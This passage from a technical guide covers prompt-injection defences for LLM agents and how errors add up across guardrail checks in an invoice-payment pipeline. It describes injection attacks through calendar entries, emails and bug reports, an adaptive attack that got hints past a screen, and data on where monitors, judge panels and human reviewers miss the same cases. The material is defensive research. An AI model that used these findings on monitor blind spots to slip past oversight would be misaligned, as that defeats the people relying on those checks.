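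*Plan-then-execute* is the least strict of the five. The model first fixes a list of tool calls, then reads the results itself and fills in the rest of each call. In the schedule example, the plan fixes the two tools and the recipient, but a malicious calendar entry can still change the body of the email. If the plan leaves the recipients open, as in "tell my regular collaborators that I'm on holiday", the injection can influence them too. Harmless-looking tools can also be misused. An agent that has committed to searching for files and moving them could still move confidential files to a public drive.

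In all five designs, the model that chooses the actions still reads the user's own request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' context-minimization pattern addresses injections in that request by later removing it from the context.

### Labels that travel with the data

The dual model design keeps an attacker's sentences away from the privileged model, but an attacker's address can still end up in the recipient field. To close this gap, the software has to track where each value came from. CaMeL, a code-then-execute system from Google DeepMind, records the sources of every value and who may read it, and ordinary code checks these records before each tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Multi-CaMeL later extended the idea to systems with several agents. It sends trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels, so the data never reaches the receiving planner as instructions (*Rethinking Access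 Control for AI Agents*, 2026).

This approach is called *information-flow control*. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) works out its rules for agents and presents FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. Each piece of data carries two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The other lists the people who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dora may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both.

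Code checks the labels before a tool call runs. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision is based on trusted data, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. Like IntentCap's leases, the first rule can apply to each argument separately. For example, an email's recipient must come from a trusted source, but its body may include text from a web search.

In an ordinary agent, these rules soon block almost everything, because a single untrusted email in the context makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results as named variables and leaves trusted results in view. If the planning model needs to know something about a hidden text, it puts a question to a quarantined model and fixes the type of the answer. A user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create the calendar event:

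1. The planning model calls the email tool, and software stores the emails as variables.
2. The quarantined model reads them and answers whether there is a meeting request, with yes or no only.
3. The planning model sees that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model passes this variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

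One yes-or-no answer from untrusted text has now influenced the plan, and the policy has to permit this. An attacker can still add an unwanted meeting to the calendar by asking for one.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated tasks in four settings, with attacks hidden in the data that the tools return. These are the shares of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

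| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack (team chat) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The ordinary agent without checks fell for 152 attacks. With label checks, neither agent fell for any, after the researchers excluded cases that the test counted wrongly or that the policy allowed. The checks reduced the share of tasks completed by about 34 percentage points for FIDES and 42 for the ordinary agent. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the variables better, and FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. The paper also reports that FIDES with o1 completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, but both ran without label checks in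 that comparison, so it leaves out most of the reduction in completed tasks caused by security.

Some of the lost tasks were ones the rules are meant to prevent. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the agent cannot do if the file is untrusted.

The zero result also depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so the test could not expose a field that a developer had wrongly trusted. They also left the typed answers out of the tests, so the results cover only the variables and labels. Labels prevent the agent from copying a secret to the wrong person, but its choice of tool calls can still reveal private information. For example, someone who sees that the agent booked a clinic appointment can guess what the private email said.

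### How much information crosses the boundary

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, give a compact notation for these designs. At each step, an agent chooses an action A using its trusted text T, the untrusted text U, and the history I of its own reasoning and actions. An ordinary agent uses all three:

A = π(T, U, I),

where π stands for the way the model chooses. Under strict separation, the privileged agent acts without the untrusted text:

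A = π_p(T, ∅, I).

The empty slot gives the same exact guarantee as text that a component never received, as long as nothing from U has entered the history. Some designs relax this and let the privileged agent read a restricted message Ũ, which a quarantined agent derives from U:

A = π_p(T, Ũ, I).

What an attacker can do then depends on which messages Ũ can be. The amount of information in a message is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible messages, measured in bits:

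| What may cross | Most information per message | What a manipulated reader can send |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | Nothing |
| Yes or no | 1 bit | The wrong answer |
| One of 50 listed values | 5.6 bits | A wrong value from the list |
| A hint of 100 characters | About 660 bits | A false claim or a short instruction |
| Free text | No limit | Any instruction, at any length |

FIDES ranks types in the same way, so a policy can allow an action based on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but block one based on a free-text answer from the same email.

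Small messages add up if the agent can ask many questions, and a long list of numbers could encode a sentence. The number of bits also doesn't measure the damage a wrong answer can do. If the question is "Should the company pay this invoice?", a wrong one-bit answer is enough to lose the money. A narrow channel prevents an attacker from giving the privileged agent new instructions, but the developer still has to consider what happens if every answer is false.

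### Typed fields in place of text

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the component that reads untrusted text can pass only four types of data to the component that acts: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values, and choices from a set of options the developer wrote. The developer enforces these types with constrained decoding and can combine several fields in one message. Any list in a message has a small maximum length, so that nobody can encode text in it. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues built three agents this way, each for a task in which the acting agent needs information from untrusted text.

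The shopping agent needs customers' opinions of a product. A quarantined model reads each review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent uses the median of each score across reviews, so a single manipulated review has little effect.

The scheduling agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of time slots. It also stores a description of the meeting as a variable, which the privileged agent can add to the calendar without reading.

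The bug-fixing agent has the hardest task because it never reads the bug report. The quarantined model returns the bug type, chosen from a list of about 50, and the file and line numbers where the fault may be. A planner uses these to write three repair plans. A judge that has read the report picks one and returns only its number, and the privileged agent then repairs the code.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, ordinary design | Tasks completed, typed fields | Attacks succeeded, ordinary design | Attacks succeeded, typed fields |
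|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, and the tests only confirmed them. Typed fields caused no measurable loss when a few numbers or time slots held what the agent needed. They reduced the number of completed tasks by a third in bug fixing, where the report's explanation of the problem matters. Finding a good set of fields also took work, and Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 bug reports to develop theirs.

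False information still gets through. A malicious bug report can send the agent to the wrong file or make the judge pick the worst of the three plans. Jacob and colleagues don't count this as prompt injection, because the agent still works on its assigned task, but they acknowledge that such attacks can do harm.

### Short hints in place of typed fields

Twin Agent tries to recover the lost tasks by allowing text across the boundary, in small amounts. An *Explore Agent* reads everything, including the untrusted text, but can't act. A *Safe Agent* acts but does not read the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent may send a hint H of at most b characters:

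H = π_e(T, U, I), with length(H) ≤ b
A = π_s(T, H, I).

In both lines, I is the Safe Agent's history. A quarantined model that fills in a form has to decide what matters in a long bug report without knowing what the privileged agent has already tried. The Explore Agent can see the Safe Agent's history, so it can send only the information still missing for the next step. If the Safe Agent has already opened the right file, the hint might be only that dates before 1970 cause the error.

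Two further safeguards protect the Safe Agent. A language model screens each hint for prompt injection and blocks suspicious ones, and the Safe Agent's prompt includes a reminder to treat hints as background information.

Hu and colleagues tested the design with hints of up to 100 characters on 232 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in open-source software, and with hints of up to 200 characters on AgentDojo.

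| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Strict separation, no messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary agent | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

The averages are as good as the ordinary agent's, but in AgentDojo's team chat setting, completed tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. The other three settings improved. CaMeL's score is a little below the figure of about 35% that its developers reported, because the researchers allowed it 3 attempts instead of 10 to save money.

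The attacks in the table were fixed texts that took no account of the defence. Hu and colleagues also built an attack on SWE-bench Lite that was adapted to it. They used an automated search for short hints that would make the Safe Agent write or delete a file, and a second injection to make the Explore Agent pass them on. The second injection always worked, so an attacker can control the Explore Agent completely. In single-step tests, the Safe Agent never obeyed the hints. Over whole tasks, malicious hints got past the screening in 57 of the 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those (4.7% of all cases).

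They reran these 11 cases five times each without a single success and concluded that the failures were random. But zero successes in 55 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%, so the reruns do not show that the attack is weaker than it first appeared. An attacker can also try again. If each malicious report has a 4.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 62%.

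The difference between single steps and whole tasks may also arise because the limit applies to each hint, and a long task can include dozens. The hints stay in the Safe Agent's history, so the attacker's text can add up to well over 100 characters.

Hu and colleagues varied the limit on hint length from 50 to 200 characters and also tried removing it. Longer hints helped the agent complete more tasks but also made attacks succeed more often. They measured task completion on only 20 tasks and attack success in ten runs of the search for each setting, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. With limits of 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

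Twin Agent's security rests on the observation that attacks on the newest models tend to need long texts. Nothing in how a model computes its output rules out a short attack that works, and the observation could stop holding with the next model or method of attack. The researchers call Twin Agent secure by design but acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks might defeat it. They also assume that untrusted text can reach the Safe Agent only through the hint. On SWE-bench Lite the Safe Agent reads the repository's files, so the assumption holds only if nobody has planted an injection in the code.

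Jacob and colleagues used the same model and similar bug reports, so comparing the two designs shows how much the guarantee reduces task completion. Typed fields kept out all of the attacker's text but lowered completion by 23 points, while hints let some of the text in with no measurable drop. Hints may be the better choice where people review each change before it takes effect, as programmers often do with a bug fix. They are much less suitable for payments that nobody reviews.

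### A checker that does not read the page

An agent that browses the web can't easily avoid reading untrusted text, because it has to read a page to find out what it can click. Google's agent for Chrome therefore lets its planning model read the pages and uses a separate model to check its actions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes this second model, the User Alignment Critic, which approves or vetoes each action the planning model proposes. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. After a veto, the planning model gets feedback and tries again, and it can return control to the user if it keeps failing.

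*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an indirect prompt injection as a case where the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. The designs above deal mainly with the first condition, by keeping such instructions away from the component that acts. The critic checks the second and vetoes an action that doesn't fit the user's goal, whether the cause was an injection or the planner's own mistake.

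How well the critic is isolated depends on the metadata, which Parker does not specify. If the metadata includes the planning model's justification for its action, a malicious page could influence the critic through that text. The critic also has less information than the planning model, so it might approve a purchase that looks right from the product's name and miss a condition further down the page.

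Chrome's design also limits the agent to reading and acting on websites that are relevant to the task, and the component that judges relevance doesn't see page content either. The first version simplified this to one list of sites where the agent may both read and act, with no separate read-only list. The agent is also meant to ask the user before it pays for something or sends a message. Google published no figures for completed tasks or successful attacks with these measures, so their effects on usefulness and security can't be compared with those of the research systems.

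### An invoice pipeline with typed fields

The extractor's schema already restricts most of its output, but some fields still hold text that the supplier wrote. To close the channel, the developer makes the extractor a quarantined component and lets only typed values reach the payment agent:

| In the email | What reaches the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Sender's address | The supplier's number, which code looks up after checking that the address is genuine |
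| Order number | Six digits, or "not stated" |
| Total | A whole number of cents |
| Currency | EUR, GBP or USD |
| Invoice number | The name of a variable, which code fills in when it records the payment |
| Bank account | "On file", "not on file" or "not stated", which code determines by comparison |
| Anything else | Yes or no: does the email contain more than an invoice? |

The matcher reads the supplier's descriptions of the goods, so it is quarantined too. It has no tools and returns "same goods", "different goods" or "unclear".

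The developer can replace the clerk's note, which might quote the email, with three buttons: pay, reject and hold. Every input then has a defined data type, so ordinary code can apply the company's payment policy. The payment agent is no longer needed because there is no text left to interpret.

An email that takes complete control of the extractor can now only make it return false values. It can't send money to an account that appears only in the email, or make the pipeline treat the payment as approved by a manager. It also can't trigger a payment on another supplier's order, because code identifies the supplier from the sender's address and checks that the order belongs to that supplier. Typed fields don't prevent overcharging within the order's limit, invoices for goods that never shipped, double billing, or payment to a false account already in the supplier's file. Companies faced these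 frauds before they used language models, and the usual remedies still apply, such as a phone call before anyone changes a bank account.

An attacker can still deceive the quarantined components. A supplier can describe the wrong goods in words that make the matcher return "same goods". An injection can set the last field to "no" and keep a suspicious email away from the clerk, but this gains a fraudster little, since they could leave the suspicious sentence out of the email instead.

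The extra work falls on the clerk. If 120 of the company's 1,000 monthly emails contain a question, a correction or a notice about substitute goods, the last field sends all 120 to the clerk. A 100-character hint would let a payment agent handle some of them. "Delivery charge of 40 euros, agreed by phone" is a useful hint if it's true, but a dishonest supplier would write the same sentence, and a detector that looks for instructions would not flag it.

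## How errors add up when checks are combined in a pipeline

An email in the invoice pipeline passes through several model calls and perhaps a dozen checks before the company pays. Even if a developer has measured each part's error rate, the error rate of the whole pipeline also depends on whether the parts fail on the same invoices.

### Errors, false blocks and misses

If ten steps are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right in 0.99^10 = 90.4% of runs. With twenty steps, the figure falls to 81.8%.

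False blocks accumulate in the same way. Twenty checks that each wrongly block 0.5% of good invoices together block 1 − 0.995^20 = 9.5% of them. With 1,000 good invoices a month, the clerk gets about 95 that needed no attention.

Adding checks to a pipeline can reduce the number of bad invoices it misses, because a bad invoice has to get past every check. Two checks that each miss 10% of bad invoices together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still miss 10% if they miss the same invoices.

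Overlapping errors therefore hurt in one case and help in the other two. If all ten steps fail on the same runs, only 1% of runs contain an error. If all twenty checks wrongly block the same invoices, the clerk gets 5 of them instead of 95.

The developer also chooses how to combine the verdicts. These are the results for two checks that each miss 10% of bad items and wrongly block 0.5% of good ones:

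| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, full overlap | False blocks, independent | False blocks, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either check objects | 1% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Block only if both object | 19% | 10% | 0.0025% | 0.5% |

### Why checks miss the same cases

Engineers who build physical safety systems have a formula for partial overlap. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, gives the chance that two barriers both fail as

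P ≈ q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂,

where q_cc is the chance that a common cause defeats both, and q₁ and q₂ are their failure rates when there is no common cause. If q₁ and q₂ are 10% and q_cc is 2%, both fail 3.0% of the time instead of 1%. A third barrier with the same common cause lowers this only to 2.1%. *SAGE* (2026) derives this limit for guardrails and lists what they tend to share: training data, base models, lists of forbidden content, and infrastructure.

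Language models make similar mistakes even when different companies built them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Errors were more alike when the models shared a company or architecture. Pairs of accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

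Missing context is another shared cause of errors. Two classifiers that see the payment agent's note but not the supplier's email can't detect that the note misquotes the email, even if the classifiers are very different models.

Checks can also fail together because some cases are hard. Suppose one misleading note in five is hard to recognise, and each check misses half of the hard notes and none of the easy ones. Each check then misses 10% of all notes. A quarter of the hard notes, or 5% of all notes, get past both checks, although neither check influences the other. Similarly, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. A repeat of the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents also produced many shared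 failures.

### Measurements of overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly measured the overlap between checks on agents' actions. The checks were a set of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges. Yang tested them on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a guard should block.

| Pair of checks | Misses alone | Expected joint misses, if independent | Observed joint misses |
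|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Of the 59 harmful actions that one judge missed, the second judge also missed 29, or 49%. The patterns missed 7 of them, or 12%. The misses of a judge from another company, DeepSeek, overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as the misses of judges from the same company did.

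Improving one check can also fail to improve the combination. Adding a pack of patterns for cloud systems cut the pattern set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a person as misses). But the pack caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had let through, because the judges were already catching the easy cases the new patterns covered.

The evidence on whether patterns and judges miss the same cases is less firm than the evidence for pairs of judges. Yang found no significant overlap between the misses of patterns and judges but could not establish independence, because only seven cases were missed by both, which leaves a wide margin of error. On a separate collection of risky scripts, where every check missed most cases, the overlap was substantial. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks, and an attacker who knew the patterns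 could avoid them all.

Studies of judge panels use a simple measure of overlap. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ = 0.206 for ten judges built from five open models, which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each over 90% accurate on a general test, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. On a set of questions about safety, the three were worth 1.4 judges. Frontier models and small open models shared far fewer errors with each other, although adding the weaker models did not always make the majority vote more accurate.

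Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine models from seven companies were worth about 2.2 independent judges when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. These two studies tested judgements about text, not pipeline guards, but their results agree with Yang's.

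For the invoice pipeline, pairing a model with a check against the company's records is therefore better than pairing it with a second model that gets the same prompt and text.

### Time and money

Checks written as code take almost no time. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) measured 0.1 to 0.26 milliseconds per call for its rule-based checks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared several kinds of guard for simulated robots and counted only the time that the guard added per task:

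| Kind of guard | Added time per task |
|---|---|
| Written rules, no model | 0.00 s |
| One call to a guard model per check | 0.12–0.60 s |
| Model that adapts written rules to each scene | 7.6 s |
| Several models that debate each instruction | 9.7 s |
| Model that reasons about every action | 22.8 s |

How long a guard model takes depends mostly on how much it writes. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's classifier, which outputs one token, answered 90% of calls within 57 to 61 milliseconds, excluding network time. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a guard that reasoned before answering took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 seconds without reasoning. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) writes about 195 tokens for each tool call it checks. It took 0.6 seconds per call and 2.5 seconds per task, about 7% of the total time.

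Checks can run in parallel with the component if nothing takes effect until they finish. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) found that a monitor running alongside the main response raised the median time by 17%, from 46.8 to 54.8 seconds. A reviewer that waited for the finished draft raised it by 48%.

*PolicyGuard* reports the cost of having a model verify an agent's actions in 200 simulated airline-service tasks. Verification raised the total from $10.83 to $13.08 with GPT-5.4, or about 1.1 cents per task, and from $47.07 to $50.26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also added 13 to 45 seconds per task, depending on the model. That delay would annoy a customer in a live chat but hardly matters for an invoice waiting for that night's payment run. A false block costs the company far more than the model calls do, because a clerk who costs 30 euros an hour and spends three minutes on the case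 adds 1.50 euros.

### Order and first denial

EffGen, an open-source framework for agents built on small language models, lets developers chain guardrail checks on the input, before and after a tool call, and on the output (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, *EFFGEN*, 2026). Each check returns "allow" or "deny", a reason, and optionally rewritten text. The chain runs its checks in order and stops at the first denial.

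EffGen has eight checks, which cover toxic language, personal data, length, topic, prompt injection, tool call arguments, tool call results, and permission to use a tool. The permission check can also require a person's approval. Two presets bundle the checks, one with medium sensitivity for internal use and one with high sensitivity for public-facing products. Most checks match patterns or lists, so they take little compute, but an unexpected wording may get past several at once.

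If no check rewrites the text, the order of the checks affects the cost but not which items pass. Suppose check 1 costs c₁ per item and denies a share d₁ of items, and check 2 costs c₂ and denies d₂. Running check 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − d₁)c₂ per item on average, and the reverse order costs c₂ + (1 − d₂)c₁. Running check 1 first is cheaper if c₁/d₁ < c₂/d₂, which nearly always means running code checks before model checks.

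Running a cheap check before the model often saves little. If code denies 5% of invoices, it saves only 5% of the model calls, because the other invoices still go to the model. Larger savings require a cheap check that can also approve items, as in the two-stage classifiers that Anthropic built. *Gate AI* (2026) reports, from a vendor's own figures, that about 90% of requests end at the first stage. The median time was 53 milliseconds, and the slowest 5% of requests took at least 571 milliseconds. However, if the first stage approves a bad item, no later check can catch the error.

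When a check can rewrite text, the order of the checks affects the outcome. For example, EffGen's check for personal data can replace a phone number with a tag. If the next check receives the rewritten text and has to compare that number with the supplier file, it can't.

Stopping at the first denial also means that the clerk receives only one reason when there may be three, and the developer can't tell from the log how often the later checks would have caught the same items. Running every check on a random 5% of items, and on every item that code denied, would supply the missing data with little extra work.

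### Timeouts

When a check times out, the software can let the item through, which is called *failing open*, or stop it, which is called *failing closed*. Suppose a classifier times out on 2% of both good and bad items, and when it answers, it misses 10% of the bad items and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the good ones. Failing open raises the miss rate to 11.8%, and failing closed raises the false block rate to 2.5%.

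Real timeouts are rarely so evenly spread. In a cascade like Gate AI's, a limit of 500 milliseconds would cut off most of the items that needed the second stage. Failing open would then let those items through, even though the first stage could not decide them. Timeouts also affect several checks at once. If two classifiers run at the same provider, an outage disables both, which is another shared cause of failure.

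EffGen includes general tools for such failures. One sets deadlines that carry through the whole chain of calls, and another, a *circuit breaker*, stops calling a provider after repeated errors. The developer still has to choose a default for each check. A failed tone check on a reply to a supplier can fail open, but the payment checks should fail closed. Because payments wait for the bank run, the software can hold the invoice and retry the check an hour later before alerting the clerk.

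### The clerk as a check

A person who reviews referred cases also misses some and wrongly blocks others, and gets worse as the number of cases grows. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users to approve its commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that they approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one routine request in each session with a dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier caught 89%. Anthropic makes the classifier, and paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, so the gap in real use could be smaller. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*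 cites another Anthropic test, in which the classifier missed 17% of real cases of an agent overstepping its task.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to judge it, for example because it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do. Better displays may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

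Referring more cases to a human reviewer can make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose 10 of 1,000 invoices are bad. If the software refers the 60 most suspicious to a clerk, they include 7 of the bad ones, and if the clerk catches 90% of those, 6.3 are stopped on average. If it refers 400, they include 9 of the bad ones, but a tired clerk who catches half stops only 4.5.

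A classifier's miss rate also depends on the accuracy of the human reviewer. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a reviewer and let 8 through. Its miss rate is 1.4% if the reviewer catches all 47, 5.6% if the reviewer catches half, and 9.8% if nobody reviews them.

A clerk who has to do something other than click "approve" is more likely to read the case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of review in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the user confirms an action, and in the other, the user can change the action's values or add information before it runs. The clerk should also receive the original email and the order, not just the payment agent's note, since a misleading note could mislead them both.

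### An error budget for the invoices

An *error budget* sets how many errors the whole pipeline may make and divides them among its parts. Suppose the company accepts, per 1,000 invoices, 3 wrong payments and 70 good invoices referred without need. The developer estimates the errors as follows, with invented numbers:

| Error | Arises | Share that gets past the checks | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|
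| Extractor misreads the total | 20 | 25% | 5.0 |
| Matcher accepts the wrong goods | 4 | 25% | 1.0 |
| Supplier bills twice under different numbers | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Bank account is not on file | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 27 | | 6.5 |

The pipeline exceeds its budget, mostly because of misread totals. The developer could have a second model read the total again. If that model misses 25% of wrong totals independently of the other checks, wrong payments from misread totals fall from 5.0 to 1.25, and the pipeline makes 2.75 wrong payments overall, which is within budget. If it instead misses half of the wrong totals that get past the existing checks, as Yang's second judge did with the first judge's misses, the pipeline makes 4.0 wrong payments, which is over budget. The developer therefore needs to measure the second model's miss rate on cases that the existing checks let through.

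The other option is to calculate the total from the order's prices and the warehouse's count. If 80% of the misread totals that get through belong to invoices for goods, this leaves 1.0 of the 5.0 misread totals, and the pipeline makes 2.5 wrong payments. It also refers perhaps 40 correct invoices because they include delivery charges or changed prices. Ten other checks that each wrongly block 0.2% add about 20, which brings the total to about 60, within the limit of 70.

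This sum leaves out the clerk's errors. The checks now refer about 24 bad invoices to the clerk. Even a clerk who wrongly approves only 1 in 20 of them adds 1.2 wrong payments, bringing the pipeline's wrong payments to 3.7. If the clerk has to type the total from the invoice when a total fails its check, and mistypes 1 in 100, the clerk adds about 0.4 wrong payments instead, and the pipeline makes 2.9.

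The clerk's workload also needs a limit. Besides these 84 cases, the clerk reads up to 60 invoices above 5,000 euros and 120 emails that contain more than an invoice. The total is up to 264 cases, or about 13 per working day.

Checking the result directly takes a long time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of payments are wrong, the company would have to examine about 1,000 payments and find no errors. It is quicker to alter the totals on a few hundred of last year's invoices and count how many get past each check and past all of them together. EffGen can track an error budget over a moving period and send an alert when the system is using it up too fast, but somebody has to find the wrong payments first.

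### When to measure again

The numbers in a budget apply to one version of each model and one kind of input. In Yang's test, the patterns missed about 6% of harmful actions in two of the three sets of labelled actions and 53% in the third, which covered cloud systems that the patterns were not written for. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) set guard models to flag at most 10% of harmless cases. The models caught 69% to 90% of the harmful cases in one set and 24% to 52% in another, which contained prompt injections.

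A smaller share of a classifier's flags are correct when bad cases become rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. For a judge tested in *StepShield* (2026), 60% of flags were correct when 8.1% of cases were bad. If 1% were bad, about 15% would be correct.

Replacing a model changes the error rates, often by a lot. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 harmless ones, while Sonnet 5 missed 95 and wrongly flagged 4. Replacing a model also affects score thresholds, because a score of 0.9 from the new model means something different from 0.9 from the old one.

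A provider can also change the model without the developer knowing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of cases, and an older version answered 50 of them. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was the field that names the model on each call. The invoice software should therefore log that field and, whenever it changes, run the altered invoices again before the next bank run.
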